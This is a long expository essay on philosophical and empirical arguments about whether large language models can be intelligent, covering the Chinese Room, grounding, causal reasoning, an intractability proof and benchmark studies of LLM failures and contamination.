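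Even where the patchwork account is right, the ability could still be intelligent. The third premise, that applying surface regularities is not intelligence, is plausible for a table of word pairs, which could not cope with anything new, but less plausible for a large set of rules that can combine to handle unfamiliar problems. On a functional definition, intelligence depends on how far the success extends. A definition that requires a certain kind of process would have to specify how coherent the process must be, and human knowledge might not pass a very strict test. For example, most people who find their way around a city every day would draw a poor map of it.

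Gilestro mentions another position that the experiments don't rule out, that training on human writing may produce a program that simulates people talking but is not itself someone who talks. The difference could matter for beliefs, feelings or sincere promises, since a novelist can write a convincing confession without having done anything wrong. It matters less for solving problems, because a novelist whose detective solves a mystery by sound reasoning has to work out the solution, and a program that simulates a chess champion well enough to beat strong players has to find good moves.

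The evidence about mechanisms also lags behind the evidence about performance. The networks in these studies were small or have since been overtaken, and none of them was the network that produced the unit distance proof. That proof might have come from general methods like the trigonometry in the addition network, from a very large number of local rules about which technique tends to help with which problem, or from a mixture of the two. Calling the network a next-token predictor does not make any of these explanations more likely.

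## Arguments that learning from text has fixed limits

Some critics can accept that LLMs learn more than surface regularities. They argue that text lacks something intelligence requires, so more training on text would not help. They base this on the nature of meaning, the separation of language and thought in the brain, the logic of cause and effect, or the theory of computation.

### The Chinese Room

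The philosopher John Searle published his Chinese Room argument in 1980, in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers said these programs understood the stories.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room while people outside passed in questions written in Chinese. A rule book in English tells him which characters to send back, and it identifies them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand anything either. He later set out the argument roughly like this:

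1. A program handles symbols only according to their form.
2. A mind has contents, because its thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols according to their form is not enough to give them contents.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise. The argument applies to every program, wherever its rules came from, so it would still apply to a model trained on video instead of text.

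According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Gilestro supports this by pointing out that no neuron understands language, although the brain does. That is a good answer to anyone who infers that the room can't understand Chinese because the man can't. But Searle also had a version in which the man memorises the rule book and does all the work in his head. The comparison with neurons doesn't answer this version, because the man is now the whole system and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

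A defender of the systems reply can say that the man's head now contains two sets of processes. He may say yes when someone asks him in English whether he likes hamburgers, but when someone asks in Chinese, the rules may produce a no without his knowing what the question was. We can learn about the first set of processes from his ignorance of Chinese, but very little about the second. This doesn't prove that anything in his head understands Chinese, but it removes Searle's reason for being sure that nothing does.

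The size of the task also makes it hard to trust our intuitions about what the process could amount to. To produce a token, GPT-3 needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 175 billion parameters. A man doing one operation per second would need 350 billion seconds, or about 11,000 years, per token.

Searle thought that brains understand because of their biological powers, and he remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulation of someone adding two numbers does produce their sum. The disagreement is over whether simulating understanding also produces understanding, and the Chinese room thought experiment doesn't settle that.

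The argument also implies no limit on performance, since Searle assumes that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker. Rapaport mentions it as a reason to deny that an LLM is intelligent even if it passes a Turing test. The argument supports this conclusion only if intelligence requires understanding in Searle's sense.

### The octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument specifically about learning from text. They distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form to what a speaker wants to convey, usually something about the world outside language.

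In their thought experiment, two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk well. When the islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for comments, the octopus can send something like "great idea", because that has followed similar messages before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

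The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning connects the form of language to something outside it.
2. A system trained only on form never has access to what lies outside.
3. It can't work out the connection from form alone.
4. So it can't learn meaning.

The missing connection is usually called grounding. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

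The bear is a poor example of a limit on LLMs because the octopus has read only two people's messages, while an LLM's training text includes advice on bears and descriptions of what people do with sticks. Current chatbots can answer the islander. According to *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), Bender and Koller claim both that models won't learn from text how the world is arranged and that language modelling without grounding "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Better answers about bears count against the first claim but not the second.

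The third premise is also less obvious than it looks, because relations between words can reveal relations between things. The Othello network, for example, learned to represent a board from lists of moves. But relations leave something out, as we would find if we tried to explain "left" and "right" to distant aliens by radio, without referring to any object we could both observe. We could tell them that most people's hearts are slightly to the left and that a person facing north has west on the left, but everything we said would fit equally well if they had the two sides swapped. The writer Martin Gardner, who called this the Ozma problem, explained that the aliens could solve it by repeating an experiment physicists did with radioactive atoms in the 1950s. They would need to observe the world as well as read our text.

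The example supports Bender and Koller, but it also shows how little learning from text may miss. The aliens could do geometry, read maps and follow our novels without knowing which side was which. A single look at a shared object would fix the meaning of both words.

### Borrowed reference and other kinds of data

People often use words successfully without ever having encountered what the words stand for. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other English speakers could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that an LLM's words might refer to things in the same way. The model learned "elm" from people who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to someone who saw an elm.

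This reply needs some condition on who can borrow a word's reference from other speakers. A parrot that repeats "elm" is also at the end of a chain of speakers, but few people would say it is talking about trees. Putnam, at least, intended to use the word as other people do. Whether an LLM has such intentions is part of the wider dispute. The reply therefore shows that contact with elms isn't necessary for referring to them, but it doesn't show that LLMs have what is necessary.

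A more practical reply is that many models no longer learn only from text. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful LLMs also process and produce images and audio, and in some cases video, by turning these into tokens. Models that use tools also receive the results of their actions, such as an error when a program they wrote crashes. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included more than form. As Rapaport notes, they defined a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction". Their argument therefore doesn't apply directly to a model that also learns from pictures or the results of its actions.

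Adding images weakens Bender and Koller's argument but not Searle's. Searle considered a robot with a camera and replied that the camera would only give the man in the Chinese room more symbols to shuffle. The nerve impulses that travel from the eye to the brain don't look like trees either, but Searle appealed to the brain's biological powers to explain why they differ from the camera's symbols.

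Learning only from text can leave gaps in a model's knowledge of the world, as one experiment shows. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag full of popcorn with the label "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that the person would expect chocolate. When the bag was transparent, the model often answered as if the person could not see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many such errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, and found that stating what transparency implies corrected many of them. At least some of the missing knowledge was therefore something that writers seldom state but that text could supply.

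### Floridi's argument

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, describes AI as "agency without intelligence". Gilestro reconstructs his argument from several publications:

1. Intelligence requires working with meanings.
2. LLMs work statistically on the formal structure of text and not on its meaning.
3. So LLMs lack intelligence, however well they perform.

Gilestro objects that Floridi's conclusion follows from the way he set up his terms, and that no observation of an LLM could change it once someone accepts both premises. But observations can't change the conclusion of any valid argument once its premises are accepted. If all mammals have lungs and whales are mammals, then whales have lungs, and we don't need to examine one to know it. The objection is serious only if nothing could count against the premises themselves.

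The problem lies in the second premise. No one disputes that engineers build LLMs by statistical learning, but it does not follow that the resulting computation never deals with meaning. In 2023, Floridi defended the view that it never does, citing evidence such as LLMs' failures at simple mathematics and their inability to pass a Turing test. Gilestro points out that models have since overcome several of these failures, and that the argument has shifted from how well models perform to how they work. He offers to withdraw the charge of human exceptionalism if Floridi or a defender of his view specifies what would show that an LLM was working with meanings.

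Floridi and two colleagues argued in 2025 that LLMs "circumvent" the grounding problem instead of solving it. Defenders of borrowed reference could accept much of this, since they also think that people originally connected words to things. The two sides disagree about whether relying on other people's work is enough, though it has to be enough for most of what a person knows about distant countries.

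Whether the first premise is true depends on what "meaning" requires. Suppose a system works with meanings when its internal states track the situation it is reasoning about and guide its answers. Then intelligence plausibly requires meaning, and researchers have found some such states using the probes and interventions described earlier.

If meaning instead requires sensory contact with things, intelligence probably doesn't need meaning in that sense. People blind from birth can reason about colours, and they know that orange is closer to red than to blue. Mathematics is an even clearer case, because nobody has ever seen or touched a prime number. Whatever understanding the unit distance proof required can't have come from sensory contact with number fields. Sensory grounding matters more for a robot that has to pick up the left-hand cup.

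The remaining sense of meaning is Searle's, in which a system could give perfect answers and still mean nothing by them. Some people may want to reserve "intelligence" for systems that mean what they say. But by the functional definition, Searle's Chinese room is already intelligent, because it can handle any question in Chinese. Under that definition, his argument bears only on whether an LLM understands.

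### People who think without language

René Descartes thought that language was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that he believed no machine could arrange words sensibly in the endless variety of situations people can respond to. If using language well required thinking, an LLM's fluency would be good evidence that it thinks.

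Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than for thought. Part of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language. Some can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what caused an event. In a 2005 study led by Rosemary Varley, three men with severe aphasia had great difficulty with sentences in which only the grammar shows who did what to whom. They could still subtract in the right order and solve sums with brackets.

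Brain scans of healthy people show a similar separation. Certain areas respond strongly when people read or hear sentences, but respond little when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Fedorenko and her co-authors also point to people with the opposite pattern, who speak fluently but have serious difficulty reasoning.

According to these findings, human thinking relies on brain systems other than the language system. A sceptic can argue that LLMs, as models of language, therefore reproduce what people use to communicate their thoughts but not the thinking itself.

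The second premise is the weak point. An LLM is a model of language in that it takes in and produces text, but this doesn't mean that it learns only what the brain's language areas do. People used all of their mental abilities to write the training text. Writing a page of algebra, for example, uses brain areas that calculate as well as areas that handle words, and a network has to predict the next line whichever areas produced it. Some networks have learned to calculate.

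The patients had also learned to add and play chess before they lost language, partly from explanations in words. Their abilities show that an adult can go on thinking without language, but not how much of thinking a learner could pick up through language, and that might differ between humans and neural networks.

The research does raise the possibility that training on text will produce good language and patchy reasoning. In another 2024 paper, Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and several colleagues distinguished knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using it to do things in the world, which also draws on reasoning and knowledge. They found that LLMs were much better at the rules and patterns than at using language in this way. They did not rule out that LLMs could learn to do so, but suggested that a model might need specialised mechanisms, which developers could build in or training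 might produce.

The findings count more clearly against inferring thought from fluency. Freire and colleagues write that LLMs disrupt the practical link between linguistic and cognitive abilities. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text without enough evidence, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

### Three levels of causal knowledge

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels. Association concerns which things tend to occur together. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed something. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if things had been different.

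Suppose that a survey asks 100 people whether they drank coffee last night and whether they stayed up late:

| | Stayed up late | Went to bed early |
|---|---|---|
| Drank coffee | 40 | 10 |
| No coffee | 10 | 40 |

Coffee may have kept people awake. In that case, half of the people chose to drink coffee, and 80% of those stayed up, compared with 20% of the others. But staying up may instead have led people to drink coffee. In that case, half of them had a reason to stay up, and 80% of those made coffee, compared with 20% of the others. Both accounts produce exactly the numbers in the table, so asking a million more people wouldn't tell us which is true.

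The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens if the shops run out of coffee. Pearl writes $P(\text{late} \mid \text{no coffee})$ for the share of people without coffee who stay up late, and $P(\text{late} \mid do(\text{no coffee}))$ for the share who would stay up late if someone took coffee away from everyone. The first is 0.2 on either account. The second is 0.2 if coffee keeps people awake, but 0.5 if people drink it only because they are staying up.

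Experiments don't settle every counterfactual question either. Suppose we have established that 80% of people stay up if we give them coffee and 20% do if we don't. Anna drank coffee and stayed up. Would she have gone to bed early without it? Here are two populations that would both produce our experimental results:

| How coffee affects a person | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays up only with coffee | 60% | 80% |
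| Stays up either way | 20% | 0% |
| Goes to bed early either way | 20% | 0% |
| Stays up only without coffee | 0% | 20% |

In the first population, 80% of people stay up after coffee, and three quarters of them would have gone to bed early without it. So the probability that Anna would have done so is 0.75. In the second population it is 1.

In Guerzhoy's summary, Pearl argued from this in 2018 that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions, and that systems that learn only associations can't do it. The mathematics behind the second premise is sound, as the coffee example shows. Applying that premise to LLMs also requires assuming that their training data contain only associations.

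Text does include the results of interventions. A medical journal reports what happened when doctors gave one group a drug and another group a placebo. Someone on a help forum writes that the printer worked again after she unplugged it. A network that reads such reports is passive, but it can learn the results of interventions from them, just as a student can learn the results of an experiment from a book. Text also contains many explicit claims about causes.

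A sceptic can answer that repeating what people have said about causes is different from working out new ones. Matej Zečević and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and called LLMs "causal parrots". Researchers can test whether a system is able to work out new causes by letting it experiment on an unfamiliar causal structure. In the same year, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert that experimented to learn how some variables affected one another and then used what it had learned. When the agents were allowed to experiment for themselves, they could apply this strategy to causal structures that had not appeared in training, so passive training had taught them how to find causes.

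Current LLMs can often intervene in the same way. A model with access to a computer can change one line of a program, run it again and see whether the error disappears. Success in reinforcement learning on programming tasks may depend on doing this well.

Pearl's limit still applies to any person or model that has only the survey. An intelligent person reading the coffee survey would say that it doesn't show which variable influences the other and would ask for an experiment.

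### A proof that learning is intractable

The last argument comes from cognitive scientists and computer scientists who accept that human thinking is a kind of computation. Rapaport notes that, leaving consciousness aside, nobody has produced a generally accepted argument that any essential part of cognition is beyond computers. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that the obstacle is finding the right program. They claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

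A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow impractically fast as it gets bigger. A method that takes $n^3$ steps for a problem of size $n$ needs 1,000 steps when $n$ is 10 and a million when $n$ is 100. A method that takes $2^n$ steps needs 1,024 when $n$ is 10 and about $10^{30}$ when $n$ is 100.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program $A$, short enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

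$$P(\text{human-like}) \ge c + m(n)$$

- $P(\text{human-like})$ is the probability that $A$ responds as a person might to a new situation from the same source as the examples.
- $n$ is the length of a situation, written as a string of zeros and ones.
- $c$ is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random, which equals the share of all possible behaviours that are human-like in that situation.
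- $m(n)$ is a small margin, which may shrink as $n$ grows but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

If one behaviour in four is human-like, random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and a success rate of 25.01% might be enough. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding a program that does this well. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy so that an impossibility result would also cover the harder task that real engineers face.

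They then show that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, each example consists of a string $x$ and a label $y$, which is either 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
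2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, there is almost certainly none.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, given the standard but unproven assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately. They say that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

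*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects to the second step. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof gives the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. These examples can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to hide every regularity. A method that fails on them might still succeed on human behaviour, which is full of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

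The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists had known this in general terms for decades. He also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. The mathematics stays the same if the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, take the place of human behaviour. It would follow that no network could learn to classify those photographs, but one did so in 2012. It would even follow that no system could learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

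A defender of these arguments might answer that human behaviour includes the hard patterns too, because a person with pen and paper can follow any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people do this in their heads, since they can hold so little in memory. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps can be added to the training data, which makes learning easier. Without the steps, the task might be impossible to learn, but it might also be uninteresting. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and we don't treat that as evidence that anyone lacks intelligence.

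To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour precisely and show why it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning method to favour some patterns over others, because a method with suitable biases can do well on one kind of data even if it would fail on arbitrary data. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown that human-level AI is inevitable.

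Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. In his other paper that year, he adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is an intractable problem, then either the standard assumption about hard problems is wrong or something almost impossibly unlikely happened on Earth. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that no physical process could produce such creatures efficiently. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not work by learning from examples of human behaviour.

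LLMs themselves are a better reason to doubt that the theorem applies. Writing is a human behaviour, and the text so far can count as the situation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, choosing at random would almost never produce a word that a person might plausibly write next, while LLMs do so most of the time. They therefore far exceed the theorem's threshold for this one kind of behaviour, in situations thousands of tokens long. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns situations that grow without limit, and that writing is only part of what people do. Both points are correct, but then we can't use the theorem to predict at what size of situation, or for which other behaviour, learning will fail.

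The formal task also requires a system to behave as people would. A system that reasoned well in an unfamiliar way would fail, as would one that correctly answered a question everyone else got wrong. Even if the proof were repaired, it would therefore establish a limit only on how closely a machine can learn to imitate people, and someone would still have to show that intelligence requires that imitation.

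## What failures and unfamiliar problems show

An LLM that can prove a theorem may still miscount the letters in a word. We need to know what caused either result before using it as evidence about intelligence. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the difference with a student who does well by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but fails because of nerves. For machines, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions.

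An LLM may fail a task because it lacks the ability being tested or because something prevented it from using that ability. It may also succeed without the ability, by finding a shortcut.

### The letters in "strawberry"

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most LLMs of the time answered two, instead of three, when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry". The network receives a number for each piece rather than its letters. A person given only these three numbers would have to remember how each piece is spelt.

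GPT-4o got the answer right if the user first asked it to list the letters and then asked how many r's were in the list. It could therefore spell the word and count to three, but it did not combine the two steps when it answered immediately. OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out its reasoning before answering, got it right without being led through the steps, though it took about 22 seconds.

Tokens are only part of the explanation. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on many thousands of such questions. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time. The number of tokens in a word barely correlated with whether the models counted correctly (−0.05 on average, where 0 means no relation). Accuracy fell more clearly as the letter occurred more often (−0.31), so the models were also bad at keeping count.

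The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this kind of excuse. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes his view that when LLMs fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper itself suggests looking for a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, which can contain information missing from its answers to questions. For example, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model may be unable to give an answer in the required format when tested on a character's false belief, yet assign a higher probability to the right ending of the story than to the wrong one.

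Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can keep a model from showing an ability it has. A test may demand something besides the ability it is meant to measure, a model may have too little computation available before it must answer, or one process inside the network may interfere with another. Interference occurred in the small network that learned clock addition, where memorised answers still spoiled results on new sums after the network had formed its general method.

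A model's defenders can always blame a failure on some obstacle, so that explanation needs a test. LLMs did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which LLMs do badly. Researchers can test this reply by giving a model a tool that counts. If the errors disappear, counting was the obstacle, and if they remain, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely.

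### Altered school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, asked whether LLMs reason through arithmetic problems or match them to familiar ones. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school exercises, and changed the names and numbers to produce 50 versions of each. They also wrote versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant clause. In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

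The results for four of the 25 models, in per cent correct, show how much the type of change matters:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. Their best evidence is how models handled irrelevant clauses. Models tended to turn any statement into an operation, such as multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. Several models did no better even after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem, though some weaker models did.

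Changing the names and numbers in the problems provides much weaker evidence. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller, openly available models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers, and the effect disappeared in four of the eight models after accounting for this. They did not retest the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism does not affect the kiwi result.

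Newer models are less affected by some kinds of irrelevant material. In *QMFOL* (2026), a test of formal logic, adding 20 irrelevant rules lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 99.65% to 98.78%. In another logic test, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), several small open models made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules, though the accuracy of one, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell to 65% with 64 such rules. But *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that unrelated chat history cut the average score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, by 19.3% across a range of tasks. None of these tests repeats the kiwi problem, whose extra clause is tempting because school exercises rarely include irrelevant numbers.

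### Sensitivity to probable answers

If next-token training still shapes how LLMs solve problems, they should do better when the right answer is probable text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues made this prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) and tested it on tasks where probability should not matter. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

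GPT-4 also did better with common versions of a task than with rare ones. It correctly decoded a message whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, which is common on the internet, as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12 places, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The second answer is fluent and starts with the right letter, but otherwise has little to do with the message.

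The same researchers later tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason with reinforcement learning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's gap. The effect nearly vanished on other tasks. For example, o1-preview was 99.9% accurate at the rare task of forming acronyms from the second letters of words.

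This is some of the best evidence for the statistical argument, because McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction from the training goal before they tested it. It supports the modest version of the argument, that the training goal affects how LLMs perform. But a model that decodes nearly half of the most improbable messages is doing more than guessing likely sentences.

### The same question in other words

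Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on a very simple task. The model reads statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", given in random order, that together determine the order of people in a line. It must then say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. In a second version, some statements say the same thing in reverse, such as "Bob is behind Amy". Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at four settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

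| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

The first two columns show why a single low score is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The same network missed about a fifth of the questions at first, but almost none when it used more computation before each answer. The last two columns show a failure that extra reasoning did not remove. Jiang and Zhai caution that the longest lists also presented the statements differently, so length may not be the only cause.

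They hold that a system is competent at a task only if it answers correctly for every size of problem and every equivalent wording. GPT-5.4 doesn't meet that condition, but by the same standard hardly anyone who has made a slip in a long sum is competent at addition. It is also unclear which ability failed. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, so a single statement is enough to answer it. If Amy is in front of anyone, for example, she must be first. The model may have reasoned badly, or it may have missed or misread the statement it needed among 2,047. Whatever the cause, the rewording didn't change the problem, and a system with a secure grasp of "in front of" and "behind" should not lose 29 points because of it.

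### Longer and longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple group that again included Mirzadeh and Alizadeh gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $N$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^N-1$ moves. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines the experiment, the models did well with few discs, but their performance dropped sharply beyond about eight. They also wrote less reasoning once a puzzle was too hard for them.

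Critics replied that the models failed because they reached their output limit, not because they lacked the ability. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move takes ten tokens, and points out that the total grows very quickly if a model repeats the whole list of moves at every step. Occasional errors could also explain the failures. If a solver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each move wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is $0.999^{2^N-1}$.

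| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens if the list is repeated at every step | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 4,960 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million | 2% |

A small, constant error rate therefore produces what looks like a collapse, even though the solver knows the method throughout. The models, however, may have failed for a different reason.

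The claim that output limits explain the failures has not held up well. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models up to 30,000 tokens to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and no answer reached the limit. The paper concluded that the limit was not the main cause of failure. A model might still have stopped early because its training favoured shorter answers, but that would be a different kind of obstacle.

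Another criticism was that some of the larger versions of a puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, so models shouldn't be faulted for failing them. The Apple group accepted the correction but answered that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is a good reply, because a model that made one mistake per thousand moves would fail only about one 11-move solution in a hundred, and 11 moves fit into any output limit. Those models probably had real trouble following the puzzle's rules while planning.

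The Apple group also found that models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi, or on a less familiar puzzle with checkers, when the prompt supplied a method for solving it. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them. That is a serious weakness in a tool, but carrying out steps is an odd test of intelligence, since ordinary computer programs have carried out long procedures perfectly for decades and few people have called them intelligent for it.

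### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Shortcuts can make a system look more capable than it is. Mitchell describes a network from 2018 that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant lesions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical tests in which newer models remained accurate even when key inputs were missing. If a system can answer a question about a scan without the scan, a correct answer does not show that it can read scans.

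In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues looked for this problem in how models handle concepts. They asked seven models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and about 94% of the definitions were correct. But when asked to write or edit an example of a concept they had defined, the models failed about 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

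Teachers can use a few good questions to test a whole topic because they know how students usually misunderstand it. A student who answers those questions correctly has very likely understood the topic. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference is safe for LLMs only if they misunderstand things in the same ways people do. Their result shows that a correct definition from an LLM is weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a student. It does not show that the models understood nothing, since they used the concepts correctly more often than not.

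### Contamination

The most familiar shortcut is contamination, in which the test appears in the model's training data. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

A simple calculation shows how far contamination can raise a score. Suppose that a model has memorised a share $c$ of the answers and solves a share $a$ of the questions it has not seen. If the memorised questions are typical of the test, its score will be

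$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised 30% of the answers will score $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, which is 12 points too high. But the better a model is at new questions, the less it can gain from memory. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the altered school problems, so memorising all of the originals could have raised its score on the originals by only about five points.

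Researchers control contamination by using questions written after the training data was collected, keeping questions secret, altering published ones, or generating new ones by computer. These methods work well against memorised answers but less well against practice on similar problems. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o decoded every message when each letter was shifted three places along the alphabet, 80% when the shift was six, and 68% when it was nine. The procedure is the same each time, but a shift of three is much more common online, so the model had probably seen many examples of it, even if it had never seen the test messages.

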